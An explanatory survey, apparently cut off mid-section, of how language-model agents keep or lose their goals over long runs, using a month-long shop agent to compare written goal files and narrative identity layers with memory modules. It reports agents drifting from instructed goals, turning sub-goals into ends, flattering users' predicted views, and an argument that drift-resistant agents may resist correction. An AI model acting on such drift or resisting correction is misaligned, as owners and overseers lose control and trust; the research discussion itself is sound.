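# Keeping language-model agents on course: written goals and narratives compared with memory, planners and training

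## How a language-model agent gets a goal and how it can lose it

A language-model agent is a large language model (LLM) that a program runs in a loop. The model chooses an action, receives the result and chooses again. A language model by itself only takes in text and produces more text, so the program carries out the actions the model writes, such as searching the web, editing a file or ordering from a supplier. Anthropic's guide *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines agents as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop".

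Developers now let language-model agents work for hours at a time, over hundreds of steps. To accomplish anything over that many steps, an agent needs direction (some authors call it directionality), meaning whatever makes its successive actions serve one goal. An agent can start out serving the goal it received and be serving a different one a few hundred steps later. Engineers and researchers disagree about how to prevent this. Some keep a written goal outside the model, or a continuing story about who the agent is and what it is doing, and show it to the model repeatedly. Others rely on separate programs for memory, planning and control, or on training.

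For example, an agent might run a small online shop for a month. The owner wants a profit by the end of the month and sets only one limit, that the agent must never sell anything below cost. The agent can order stock, set prices, answer customers, check the bank balance and keep notes. The job is realistic, since Anthropic's *Project Vend* had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a real shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. Simulated shops have followed. *AutoVend* (2026), which tests agents that manage a network of vending machines, lists one benchmark for online sellers and another with several online stores.

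### The agent loop

The program around the model is the scaffold, which many engineers call a harness or a runtime. In *Harness Engineering*, Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026) studied the source code of eleven coding agents and summed up an agent as a model plus a harness. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how the loop runs in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The shop agent would work in much the same way.

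1. The scaffold assembles a prompt. It begins with the system prompt, the standing instructions that tell the model what its job is, and goes on to the available tools and the messages so far. The owner's sentences about profit and cost stand in the system prompt.
2. The scaffold sends the prompt to the model, which processes it as tokens (numbers that stand for pieces of text) and writes a response.
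3. The response either closes the exchange with a message or requests a tool, for instance to set the price of a blue mug at $12.
4. The scaffold runs the tool and adds the request and its result to the history.
5. The scaffold sends the whole text, now a little longer, back to the model. The cycle ends when the model writes a message without requesting a tool.

Codex labels each item in the prompt with a role. In descending order of weight, the roles are system, developer, user and assistant, so an instruction from the shop's owner should outrank a plea from a customer. Codex also resends the conversation with every request, so on day 20 the model has only the information about day 1 that is still in the text.

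That text must fit in the model's context window, which Bolin defines as the largest number of tokens the model can use in one call, counting input and output together. A month of orders, complaints and price changes would not fit, so Anthropic gave its shopkeeper note-taking tools. Codex uses compaction, in which the scaffold replaces the conversation with a shorter version once it passes a set length, then continues from there.

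Barbaste and colleagues divide the scaffold into seven parts. The shop examples below are illustrations.

| Part of the scaffold | What it does | In the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Agent loop | Alternates model calls with actions, handles failures, decides when to stop | Ends the run on day 30 |
| Link to the model | Assembles the prompt and sends it | Puts the owner's instructions ahead of the day's mail |
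| Tools and actions | Defines and carries out what the agent can do | Orders stock, changes a price |
| Memory and context | Rations the context window, keeps knowledge between sessions | Stores the wholesale cost of each item |
| Safety and permissions | Decides what runs, what needs approval and what is forbidden | Rejects a price under the recorded cost |
| Orchestration | Starts and coordinates further agents | Hands customer mail to a second agent |
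| Extensibility | Lets users add capabilities | Takes on a new tool for shipping rates |

A scaffold can be simple. The smallest in their study, Mini-SWE-Agent, has about 100 lines of code, one tool and a history that only grows.

### What reaches the model

The model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and they determine how the model responds to text. They don't change during an ordinary run. According to *Memento-Skills* (2026), developers deploy most agents with frozen weights because changing them takes data and computing power. Such an agent can draw on what its weights encode and on whatever fits in the context window.

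*Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues, 2026) puts the same point formally. It treats the model's behaviour as a policy, π(a | c; θ), which gives the probability of an action a for a context c and weights θ. Experience can influence later behaviour only through c or θ. The paper also studies an exception to the freeze, in which a small set of added weights is trained after each round of attempts at a task. But where θ stays constant, any change in the model's behaviour between day 2 and day 20 must come from the context or from chance.

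The goal of this particular shop cannot be in the model's weights, because the people who trained the model had never heard of the shop, so it has to be supplied as text. Training supplies more general tendencies, such as following system prompts or trying to please whoever is writing. These tendencies can conflict with the written goal. Anthropic speculated that Claude's training as a helpful assistant had made its shopkeeper far too willing to grant discounts.

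*AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) describes an agent's overall policy as a combination of the model's policy and the scaffold's. Both depend on a state s = (P, h), where P is the task prompt and h is the history of actions and results. A scaffold that rejects low prices therefore changes what the agent does even if the model keeps proposing them. P stays the same size while h grows, so the goal makes up a shrinking share of the text. If the owner's two sentences take up 30 tokens and the history reaches 100,000, that share is 0.03%, though a small share need not mean a small influence.

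### Four ways to lose a goal

Goal drift is a growing departure of an agent's behaviour from the goal it was given. *Technical Report* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) defines it as an agent's tendency to deviate over time from the goal in its original instructions. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) describes it as behaviour that diverges from what the system prompt specifies. Both definitions concern behaviour, which researchers can measure by comparing an agent's actions with those the goal calls for. Arike and colleagues explicitly make no claim about the model's internal states. For example, a sales agent drifts when it slides from small discounts to routine losses, but a single bad sale is just a mistake. Drift is hard to catch in progress because it "emerges gradually from locally plausible actions" (*Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems*,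 2026).

Suppose the owner opens the accounts on day 23 and finds that the agent has been selling a mug for $7 when it cost $8. This could have happened in several ways.

The sentence about cost may still have been in the prompt, but later text may have outweighed it. By day 23 the history contains many requests for discounts and the agent's replies granting them. Anthropic's guide uses the term "context rot" for the gradual decline in how accurately a model recalls information from its context as that context grows. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) also describes recent interactions that overshadow early constraints. Anthropic's real shopkeeper may have had a lapse of this kind. An employee questioned whether an employee discount made sense when nearly all the customers were employees. The shopkeeper agreed and announced a plan to end discount codes, but within days it was offering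 them again. It is unclear from Anthropic's account whether the plan was no longer in the text or was still there but outweighed by the next request.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes failing to use information from losing it, for instance when a scaffold shortens the history, and the difference matters for the repair. In the second case, the rule about cost was absent when the agent set the price. The risk of losing a rule depends on where the owner wrote it. Codex sends its base instructions in a separate field, and compaction replaces only the running list of messages. A rule in the base instructions would therefore remain, while a rule the owner added by message in the second week would remain only if the summary included it. *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) notes that the model's output stays confident and coherent after a constraint is lost, so nothing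 signals the loss. A summary can also weaken a rule, for example by changing "never sell below cost" to "keep an eye on margins".

A third possibility is that a sub-goal replaced the original goal. Agents have to break large goals into smaller ones, and this agent may have decided in the first week that a new shop needs good reviews and that cheap mugs would earn them. Reviews were then a means to profit, but by day 23 the agent is collecting them for their own sake. Arike and colleagues call it intrinsification when an agent adopts such an instrumental goal as a permanent objective. This can happen without any pressure from customers, because the competing goal comes from the agent's own plan. An agent can also drift by inaction, for example by leaving sale prices in place after its launch sale should have ended. Arike and colleagues score this separately from drift through actions.

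Finally, the goal may have been ambiguous from the start. Suppose the mug's $8 cost consists of $6.50 to the wholesaler and $1.50 for shipping, and the agent counted only the wholesaler's bill. It would then have calculated a profit of 50 cents on every mug. "Profit" is also ambiguous, since it could mean cash in the bank on day 30 or cash plus the value of unsold stock. Anthropic's guide warns against prompts that wrongly assume shared context, and an owner who has always counted shipping may never think to mention it. In these cases the agent hasn't drifted, because it never had a definite rule to depart from, but its behavior can look like drift from outside. Menon and colleagues observe that an agent given an unclear prompt may be uncertain about the goal, or may be interpreting it to suit preferences it already has.

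An owner who has kept the prompts can narrow the possibilities by checking whether the rule was in the text when the agent set the price. Repeating the rule might help if other text had outweighed it, but would not make an ambiguous rule clearer.

### Stability, competence and correctness

Stability means that an agent keeps to its goal, competence means that it achieves the goal, and correctness means that it had the right goal to begin with. An agent that loses money running a shop has not necessarily drifted from its goal. Writers on agents often confuse these three properties, and so can mistake evidence about one for evidence about another.

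An agent can be stable but incompetent. It could, for example, hold every price above cost for the whole month and fill the shelves with things nobody wants. Anthropic's shopkeeper agent was more clearly incompetent when a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that sells online for $15, and it only promised to keep the request in mind. An agent might also break the rule about cost and still end the month well in profit, because mugs sold below cost drew in customers who bought expensive lamps. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, accordingly treats goal drift as a different phenomenon from a decline in accuracy.

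The line between drift and incompetence is open to dispute. Menon and colleagues describe models that identify the correct goal but fail to pursue it effectively, and they count some of these failures as drift. A stricter reader could call them incompetence, since the agent never adopted another goal. Counting them as drift makes sense if drift is defined purely by behaviour, but a drift score may then include some incompetence.

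Whether a goal is correct depends on what the person who sets it wants. If the owner wanted a business that would last, an agent that makes its profit by ignoring complaints and letting the stock run out has kept to its goal and achieved it, but left the owner worse off. Holding to the goal more firmly would make this worse. Menon and colleagues raise a more serious version of this worry. They suggest that agents which resist drift may also lack corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction from the people responsible for them. If the owner changes the goal on day 15, an agent that changes course to match has not drifted.

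### Where direction could sit

The rule about cost could be stored in several places. The simplest is written text outside the model, such as a goal specification or a narrative layer. A goal specification states the goal, the limits on how to reach it and the test for completion. A narrative layer describes who the agent is, what it has done and where it is heading. In the shop, the goal specification might be "finish the month with more money than you started with, and never price an item below wholesale plus shipping". The narrative might describe a careful shopkeeper in her third week who has just recovered from a costly run of discounts. Both can include details that no one could have anticipated during training, but they work only while the model has the text and takes it into account.

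The rule could also be built into a module of the scaffold. A memory module would store the rule and retrieve it when needed, a planner would include it in its plans, and a controller would compare each proposed price with the recorded cost and block any price below it. Customers can't get past a price check by persuasion, but the check covers only the cases its programmer foresaw. If it checks only list prices, for example, it will miss a discount code applied at checkout.

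Developers could instead train the model to respect limits of this sort, so that it does so in any shop without being reminded. Its weights would still not contain the price of this mug. Alternatively, the owner could apply the rule by approving price changes. The owner could then settle what "cost" means when the question comes up, but would have to be there to do so.

Real agents combine these, and the mix is changing. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) treats where control sits as the decisive choice in building an agent. It predicts that control will move from the scaffold into the weights as developers train models on the results of their actions. This may make agents more robust, but it would leave fewer points at which an outsider can inspect or stop them. Barbaste and colleagues compared versions of the same scaffolds three months apart and found that rules of behaviour had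 moved from the prose of the prompt into the scaffold's configuration. On either account, other parts of the system are taking over some of what plain written instructions used to do.

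## The case for a written goal or story kept outside the model

The shop owner could keep the rule about cost in text that the scaffold shows to the model. The argument for this is that a language model continues the text it is given. If that text describes a shopkeeper who checks her costs, has turned down a string of low offers and wants to end the month in profit, the likely continuation is that she refuses the next low offer. Supporters of the proposal hope that giving an agent a written identity, past and aim will keep its actions consistent without any change to the model's weights.

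Wherever the goal is stored, it has to reach the model as text. Perrier and Bennett (2026) argue in *Time, Identity and Consciousness in Language Model Agents* that an agent's working identity at any moment is whatever is in the tokens the model is processing. Older kinds of software agents kept their beliefs, desires and intentions in permanent data structures and consulted them together whenever they acted. A language-model agent has no such structure unless the scaffold provides one.

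Written goals are also easier to work with than goals trained into a model's weights. The owner can read the text, and can change the agent's aim on day 15 by editing a line. If the owner switches to another company's model, they can keep using the same file. After a loss, they can check exactly what text the agent was given.

### From a repeated sentence to a running story

The simplest version is a goal statement that the scaffold puts in every prompt. A 30-token statement adds 30,000 tokens over 1,000 model calls, which is very little if each call already contains many thousands of tokens.

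Developers of coding agents usually put an instruction file, often called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, in the project's folder, and the agent loads it at the start of each session. The file typically lists commands, conventions and rules. *Rule Taxonomy and Evolution in AI IDEs* (2026) reports that such files are the most widely adopted of eight ways to configure coding agents on GitHub, and that developers revise them often. An identity file works the same way but describes the agent instead of the project. The philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini discuss an example from Smallville, a simulated town that Park and colleagues built in 2023. Each character began with a written backstory that gave its occupation, relationships and goals.

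Smallville's characters also had a self-narrative that grew during the simulation. The scaffold added each observation to a "memory stream", had the model draw general conclusions about the character's values and relationships, and used the important entries to plan the next day. One character, Sam Moore, woke up with the goal of running in a local election and spent the day asking his neighbours for votes.

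For the shop, a goal specification might read:

> Goal: have more money in the bank at the end of day 30 than at the start of day 1. Unsold stock does not count.
> Limit: never sell an item for less than its wholesale price plus shipping, after all discounts.
> Completion: record the final balance once every order has been shipped or refunded.

A narrative layer might cover the same ground like this:

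> You run a small online shop, now in its third week. In the first week you gave a discount to anyone who asked, and by Friday you had sold eleven mugs at a loss. Since then you have checked each item's cost before agreeing to a price, and learned to say no politely. The bank balance is back where it started. You intend to finish the month with more money than you started with, and you will not sell at a loss again.

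The specification settles questions that the story leaves open, such as whether shipping counts as a cost and whether a discount code can take the price below cost. The story supplies a precedent and a reason, which might help the agent with a case the owner never thought of. The story also needs upkeep, because it will be out of date by week four. A later section covers tests of whether it steers an agent any better than the specification.

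### What instruction files do to a coding agent

Much of the controlled evidence on standing text comes from instruction files. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Code with one model, Codex with two and Qwen Code with one. The tasks were 300 from SWE-bench Lite, an established set of programming problems, and 138 new ones from 12 lesser-known projects whose developers had written instruction files. Each agent attempted every task without an instruction file and with a model-generated one, and also attempted the new tasks with the developers' own file. An attempt succeeded if the resulting code passed all the tests.

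The files made no significant difference to success. Generated files lowered it by 0.5% on SWE-bench Lite (p = 0.87) and by 2% on the new tasks (p = 0.37), while developers' files raised it by 2.4% (p = 0.21). Generated files increased costs by 20% to 23%, and developers' files by up to 19%.

This wasn't because the agents ignored the files. They used uv, a tool for managing Python packages, 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and fewer than 0.01 times when it didn't. With a file, they also ran more tests and searched more of the code, which raised the cost. Many of the files included an overview of the project, but these overviews didn't help agents find the relevant code sooner.

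Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, studied why agents fail. Claude Code and Codex completed 288 runs with no context file, with the file in every prompt, or with reference pages they could look up. Success rates all fell between 53% and 59%, and the file had no measurable effect. In the near misses, the agents mostly had the information they needed but lacked the skill. One built a whole optimisation step correctly except for a bug. With only 17 tasks, however, the study would have detected even a 30-point effect just 57% of the time. Khatri also notes that Lulla and colleagues found shorter running times with instruction files, so the cost results conflict as well. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026) describes the results of controlled studies as mixed on both success and cost.

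These success rates measure competence. Written instructions also changed what the agents did, which matters more for keeping them on course. In one of Khatri's projects, the file warned that the full test suite takes over 20 minutes. Claude Code ran the full suite 3.67 times per attempt without the file and 2.44 times with it in the prompt, although this exploratory result rests on a handful of tasks.

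McMillan (2026), in *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, isolated the effect of a written instruction by using a file that told Claude Code to begin every function with the comment "// @tracked". Without the file, the comment never appeared in 1,669 functions. Across 1,650 sessions, compliance did not detectably depend on the length of the file (25 to 500 lines), the position of the instruction, the number of files or the presence of a contradictory rule in a second file. But the odds of compliance fell by about 5.6% with each further function the agent wrote in a session. The decline was uneven, and McMillan noticed it during the analysis rather than setting out to test for it. For an owner planning a month-long run, it is still probably a bigger concern than the layout of the file.

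Compliance is less consistent in ordinary projects. Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026), in *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, matched 621 versions of instruction files to 6,541 sets of changes that agents had made in 268 projects, and used scripts to check the instructions one at a time. Where the scripts could measure compliance, agents followed the files more often than not, but the instructions split sharply into those they followed consistently and those they essentially never followed. An average compliance rate is therefore a poor guide to whether a particular rule will work. Some rules may have no effect, and developers have to check the agent's work to find out which.

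Agents can also keep following a file after it is out of date. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) cites an experiment by Xu and Wu in which Claude Code and Codex followed an outdated instruction file in about 90% of choices, unless the prompt included a one-sentence fix. An owner who changes the goal in conversation but forgets to update the file may find the agent still pursuing the old one. The same paper cites ContextCov, a tool that turns written rules into checks outside the model. Compliance was 88.3% with the checks and 67.0% with the rules in the prompt alone. Written instructions evidently influence coding agents, but they aren't the most reliable option for rules that a program can check.

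### Sophia, an agent with a life story

Instruction files contain little about who the agent is. *Sophia* (Sun, Hong and Zhang, December 2025) is the most developed attempt to give an agent a continuing identity. It starts from psychology's division between fast, intuitive thinking (System 1) and slow, deliberate thinking (System 2). In the paper's agent, also called Sophia, System 1 handles perception and action, such as reading a web page or clicking a button. System 2 is a language model that works out how to reach the current goal. The paper adds a "System 3", which chooses the goals and maintains the agent's identity.

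At the centre of System 3 is an executive monitor, a program that runs all the time. They write its choice at time t as

(gₜ, Rⁱⁿᵗ, βₜ) ~ π₃(· | ζₜ, MEMₜ, Selfₜ)

Here g is the next goal, Rⁱⁿᵗ is an internal reward and β sets how that reward combines with reward from the task. The choice depends on the current context ζ, the memories the scaffold has retrieved and the agent's model of itself. The agent's identity therefore helps select its goals, while in a simpler design it would only appear at the top of the prompt. To choose, the monitor uses several model calls to draft a tree of partial plans. A second model removes plans that are illogical or unsafe, and the monitor picks the most promising one left. Afterwards it compares the predicted reward with the actual one.

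Four modules support the monitor.

- The memory module keeps a graph of goals, experiences and self-assessments, which is supposed to give the agent a stable narrative identity across restarts.
- The user model tracks what each user wants, knows and feels.
- The self-model lists the agent's abilities and current state. It also contains a "terminal creed", five sentences that stay fixed, and System 3 checks every action against them.
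- The hybrid reward module combines success at the task with internal rewards for curiosity, mastery and coherence. In the trial, System 3 wrote the internal rewards as sentences.

Sun and colleagues gave their agent Sophia the long-term goal "Grow from a novice sprite into a knowledgeable and trustworthy desk companion". They ran the agent in an offline browser with a simulated feed of a user's moods and activities. Their introduction describes a 24-hour deployment, but their results cover 36 hours. The model's weights stayed fixed throughout.

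First-attempt success on hard tasks (those with more than eight steps) rose from 20% to 60% over the 36 hours. The "40% gain" in the paper's abstract is this rise of 40 percentage points. Reasoning steps on recurring problems fell by about 80%, to three or four, which implies 15 to 20 at the start. When the user was idle, Sophia set its own tasks and completed 13 of them between hours 12 and 18.

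Both percentages are relative to Sophia itself earlier in the run. For the idle period, the comparison is with an ordinary reactive agent, which would have stopped. Sun and colleagues did not test whether removing the creed, the self-model or the narrative memory changed performance. They leave those tests, and comparisons with other designs, to future work, and they call the trial exploratory.

It is therefore hard to credit the story with the results. The paper attributes the drop in reasoning steps to episodic memory, because the scaffold stored the reasoning that had solved a problem and retrieved it when the problem recurred. A plain log of solved problems, with no creed or identity, might have done just as well, and the improvement on hard tasks could have the same cause. Both figures also measure competence, and the trial did not test whether the agent would keep to its creed when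 someone pushed against it. The results do support a more modest claim, that an agent can improve through stored text while its weights stay the same.

The evidence for the narrative part is qualitative. Every sub-goal and reward mentioned at least one line of the creed. For instance, after opening a breathing exercise for a stressed user, Sophia recorded that it had "honoured Creed". But System 3 wrote these assessments itself, so they mainly show that Sophia kept using the language of its creed.

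A model that writes its own continuing story may also start repeating itself. *A long-novel coordinate system, used in reverse*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum by an engineering undergraduate in China, argues that models writing very long fiction lack a separate level of control over how the story is told, so events pile up without forming stages and the same problem returns with small variations. An agent's autobiography could plausibly develop the same problems over several months. The essay is about novels and relies on the student's own reading and a few published findings, with no measurements of its own, so it is a reason to test self-written narratives but not yet evidence against them.

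### When the story and the actions come apart

Sophia's tendency to cite its creed raises a general objection that Perrier and Bennett's three layers of agent identity help describe. Narrative identity is what the agent says about itself. Functional identity is what it is currently set up to do, including its active goals, policies and plans. Implementation identity is what the scaffold has actually put in place, such as the words in the context window, the contents of memory and the permissions on each tool.

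In their example, a user asks an agent whether it cares about privacy, and the agent replies that it never stores personal data, while its memory module is writing raw conversations to disk. The agent isn't lying in any strong sense, since the model has no access to the facts that make its answer false. A coherent self-description need not govern what the shop agent does either. It could describe itself every morning as a shopkeeper who never sells at a loss while an old discount code still causes it to sell below cost.

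The timing of information can cause a subtler failure. Suppose an identity has several ingredients, such as a role, a goal and a limit. Perrier and Bennett ask whether each ingredient is active at some point within a stretch of steps, which they call occurrence, or whether all of them are active at the same step, which they call co-instantiation. Writing ◇p for "p holds at some step in the stretch", they use a standard fact of modal logic:

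◇(p ∧ q) implies ◇p ∧ ◇q, but the reverse does not follow.

An agent might have the rule about cost in its prompt only on even-numbered steps and the mug's wholesale cost only on odd-numbered ones. Both appear in every stretch of two steps, so the agent scores 100% on what the paper calls weak persistence. It scores 0% on strong persistence because they never appear together. The agent can answer questions about either one but never sets a price with both in its prompt. Retrieving more text can make this worse, since long passages may push part of the identity out of the context window.

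Perrier and Bennett also derive a limit on how much drift reminders can repair. If D is the set of ingredients that have drifted and P is the set that a prompt can change, a prompt can recover at most a share |P ∩ D| / |D| of the drift. Suppose the shop agent has lost the rule from its prompt and someone has also switched off its price check. A message from the owner can restore the rule but not the check, so it can repair at most half of the drift.

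This objection applies much more strongly to a long, scattered biography than to a short goal statement. If the scaffold puts the whole statement in every prompt, all its parts are present at every decision. Perrier and Bennett themselves suggest pinned identity blocks as one remedy, along with program state that persists between steps and gates that stop an action until the required limits are active. But the instruction-file studies found that agents can fail to follow instructions even when they are in the prompt. Perrier and Bennett's paper is purely theoretical, and proves that these failures are possible without measuring how common they are.

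The same two researchers had already tried some measurement. Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Agent Identity Evals*, proposed five scores:

- identifiability, whether repeated copies of the agent give the expected name and role;
- continuity, whether it recalls information from earlier in a session;
- consistency, whether it gives compatible answers to rephrased questions;
- persistence, whether its account of itself and its goals stays stable across sessions;
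- recovery, whether it returns to its original state after a disturbance.

In small tests on GPT-4o-mini, identifiability was zero in all five experiments, though a less strict scoring rule might have given a higher figure. In the memory experiment, the agent had a perfect persistence score both with and without a retrieval system but planned better without one, so a stable self-description did not guarantee good work. These were worked examples on a small, now old model, and they are weak evidence of how today's agents would score.

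### Are readable goals easier to align?

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini go much further, arguing in an essay for Open Philanthropy's AI Worldviews Contest that agents with goals in natural language would greatly reduce the risk of humans losing control of advanced AI. They call a system fully aligned if it has an acceptably low probability of seeking power, and they think such agents ease three problems that make full alignment hard to achieve through training.

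Reward misspecification is one problem with training a system by reward. The developer has to express the goal as a mathematical function, and may express the wrong one. In a boat-racing game, a system that earned points for hitting targets along the course learned to circle in a lagoon and hit the same targets repeatedly. The owner of a language agent can instead write the goal in words, such as "finish the race".

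Another is goal misgeneralisation, where a system succeeds in training by learning a different goal from the intended one. An agent that had to collect apples and avoid monsters learned to collect shields, and kept collecting them when there were no monsters. A language agent has its desires and plans in separate written entries, so it can treat shields as a means and drop them when they stop being useful. Plain language can also distinguish between features that always appeared together in training. If a system has only seen yellow diagonal lines, its training doesn't determine whether it should look for the colour or the shape, but a sentence could specify which.

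The last problem is that neural networks are hard to interpret. People can read the beliefs, desires and plans that a language agent's scaffold feeds to the model, and use them to explain the agent's actions much as they would explain a person's.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think language agents should lower the chance of catastrophe from misalignment by roughly a factor of ten. They start from a chance of about 10% if artificial general intelligence arrives, which is the product of four probabilities that Carlsmith assigned in 2021 (0.4 × 0.65 × 0.4 × 0.95). They base the tenfold reduction on judgment rather than experiment.

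One objection is that a trained neural network still has to interpret the file. Their own essay gives examples of how such training can go wrong. Language models trained on human approval adjusted their answers to match the views they predicted users would hold, and InstructGPT, which was meant to give helpful answers to harmless questions, explained how to steal without getting caught. With a written goal, the developer doesn't have to invent a reward function for the race, but the model that interprets "finish the race" was trained in the same sort of way. It may understand the sentence perfectly and still act on some other tendency.

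An agent with a written goal can still mistake a means for an end. The shop agent that began chasing good reviews for their own sake had the owner's real goal in its prompt all along. The three identity layers also limit how much a reader can learn from the file, since a desire written there explains an action only if it helped cause that action.

Natural language can be ambiguous too. In the mug example, "cost" might or might not include shipping. Written goals still have the advantage here, because an owner who notices the ambiguity can fix it by adding three words. The strongest argument for readable goals is that they are easy to state and correct, while the case that the agent will pursue them is weaker.

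The argument also depends on how developers build agents. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini acknowledge this, and call for more research on language agents partly because developers' choices will decide how widely such designs spread. If developers train more of the planning into the weights, the file will explain less of what the agent does, however clearly the owner has written it.

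## The case for memory modules

An agent that runs a shop for a month accumulates far more information than its owner could put in a goal file. For example, a wholesaler raises a price, the agent promises a customer a refund, or a discount code turns out to work twice on the same order. Advocates of memory modules think agents go off course mainly because the fact or commitment that should determine a decision isn't in their context when they make it. They propose storing this information outside the context window and retrieving what the agent needs for each decision.

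*Remember When It Matters* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "behavioral state decay" for when task requirements, failed attempts, diagnoses and unfinished sub-goals stop influencing what an agent does next. For example, an agent may note a requirement early on and then violate it while fixing an unrelated bug, or retry a command that has already failed. The term covers both text that has been lost and text that is still in the prompt but ignored. A larger context window would help only with lost text.

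### How a memory gets back into the prompt

Memory modules differ, but most follow roughly these steps.

1. After an event, the scaffold writes a short entry with the time, such as "Day 12: the wholesaler now charges $6.50 for a blue mug".
2. An embedding model converts the entry into a vector, a list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings get similar vectors.
3. Before the agent acts, the scaffold does the same with the current situation, for example "a customer offers $7 for a blue mug".
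4. The scaffold scores the entries and copies the best ones into the prompt until they fill the space set aside for them.
5. As new information arrives, the scaffold may rewrite or delete old entries, although some modules only ever add.

The model sees only the entries that the scaffold selects, so a great deal depends on the score. The best-known formula comes from Smallville, the simulated town, and appears in *Generative Agents* (2023):

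score = α₁ · recency + α₂ · importance + α₃ · relevance

Recency is 0.995ʰ, where h is the number of game hours since the scaffold last retrieved the memory. Importance is a rating from 1 to 10 that the language model assigns when the scaffold creates the memory. For example, cleaning a room got a 2 and asking someone out on a date got an 8. Relevance is the cosine similarity between the memory's vector and the vector for the current situation, which measures how nearly the two point in the same direction. The scaffold rescales each of the three measures so that the lowest value among the memories becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1, and gives each measure a weight of 1.

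Suppose the shop agent has three memories when the customer offers $7 for the mug. The scaffold last retrieved the owner's rule 480 hours ago, a customer's question one hour ago and a note about packing tape 48 hours ago. The importance ratings and similarities below are invented. Each arrow points from the raw value to the rescaled one.

| Memory | Recency | Importance | Relevance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
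| "Never sell below cost" | 0.09 → 0 | 9 → 1 | 0.60 → 0.80 | 1.80 |
| "A customer asked if the blue mug is dishwasher-safe" | 0.995 → 1 | 2 → 0.125 | 0.70 → 1 | 2.13 |
| "Ordered packing tape" | 0.79 → 0.77 | 1 → 0 | 0.20 → 0 | 0.77 |

If the prompt has room for only one memory, the agent considers the offer after seeing the dishwasher question but not the rule about cost. A real module would retrieve more than one entry, but a busy shop might have dozens of recent messages about mugs that outrank the rule. The longer the rule goes without being retrieved, the less likely it is to be retrieved later, because recency depends on the last retrieval. The rule would have scored 2.28 and ranked first if the scaffold had retrieved it 24 hours earlier.

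Doubling the weight on importance would also put the rule first, by 2.80 to 2.25. A safer fix is to include the goal in every prompt, so that it doesn't depend on retrieval. Smallville did something similar when its characters planned their days, by starting those prompts with a summary of the character's traits and recent life. But a builder who stores the goal as an ordinary memory takes the risk shown in the table, and *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (2026) reports that most retrieval-based memory systems still use this scoring scheme.

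### A separate agent for reminders

A memory can be relevant when the agent has no need of it. Wu and colleagues, who work at Meta, therefore put a second language-model agent in charge of reminders in a system they published in July 2026. The agent doing the task, which they call the action agent, stays unchanged. In their main tests, the memory agent runs at every step. It reads the task description, the last eight messages and its own memory bank, which has three parts:

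- Knowledge covers facts that should hold throughout the task. In the shop, one entry might be "a blue mug costs $8 including shipping".
- Procedural memory records attempts and how they turned out, such as "the spring discount code took two mugs below cost on day 9".
- Status is a private note on progress and unresolved risks, which the action agent never sees.

The memory agent works in two phases. With x for the task description, wₜ for the recent messages and Bₜ for the bank at step t, Wu and colleagues write them as

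Bₜ ~ π_edit(· | x, wₜ, Bₜ₋₁)
iₜ ~ π_intervene(· | x, wₜ, Bₜ)

In the editing phase, the memory agent can update the status note, save a fact, save an attempt or delete an entry. It then chooses whether to send the action agent a short reminder, which the scaffold adds to that agent's next prompt as temporary text. The memory agent is meant to stay silent unless a stored item is likely to affect the next action, and to avoid general advice.

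Wu and colleagues tested the system on two benchmarks. Terminal-Bench 2.0 consists of command-line tasks, and in τ²-Bench, agents serve simulated airline, retail and telecom customers under company rules. Adding Claude Opus 4.6 as the memory agent raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's score from 37.6% to 45.9% on Terminal-Bench, or seven more tasks out of 85, and from 55.0% to 61.8% on τ²-Bench.

Opus 4.6 is a stronger model than Sonnet 4.5, so some of this gain may come from Opus's ability rather than from memory. When Opus 4.6 served as both the main agent and the memory agent, it gained 2.4 points on Terminal-Bench (two tasks) and 2.5 points on τ²-Bench (about seven of 278 tasks). Opus 4.6 alone scored 66.2% on τ²-Bench, well above Sonnet with Opus as its memory agent, but on Terminal-Bench the pair beat Opus alone, 45.9% to 43.5%.

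The researchers then removed parts of the system, keeping Sonnet 4.5 as the customer-service agent in τ²-Bench. They also tried Mem0, a general memory product, which retrieved the ten best-matching entries.

| Version | Airline | Retail | Telecom | Average of the three domains | Average over all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 68.0% | 49.1% | 55.3% | 57.5% | 55.0% |
| Full system, free to stay silent | 78.0% | 57.0% | 57.9% | 64.3% | 61.2% |
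| Reminder at every step | 72.0% | 58.8% | 59.6% | 63.5% | 61.5% |
| Whole bank shown at every step | 74.0% | 52.6% | 57.9% | 61.5% | 58.6% |
| Reminders without a bank | 62.0% | 54.4% | 66.7% | 61.0% | 60.8% |
| Mem0 | 68.0% | 59.6% | 58.8% | 62.1% | 60.8% |

(The full system's overall score is 61.2% here and 61.8% in the main results because its retail score differs by two tasks.)

Wu and colleagues claim in their abstract that selective reminders outperform constant ones, but the results are close to a tie. Selective reminders lead by 0.8 points if the three domains are weighted equally, and constant reminders lead by 0.3 points if all tasks are. Wu and colleagues attribute the 0.3-point difference to ordinary variation between runs, and the same could be true of the 0.8-point difference. The six-point lead in the airline domain comes from only three tasks.

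The evidence is stronger against showing the action agent the whole bank, which scored about 2.6 points lower than the full system on both averages. The version without a bank came within half a point of the full system over all tasks, which is harder to explain if the benefit comes from memory. Much of it may come from having a strong second model watch the recent steps. But the airline agent did worse with this version than with no help, which suggests that stored facts matter in some kinds of work.

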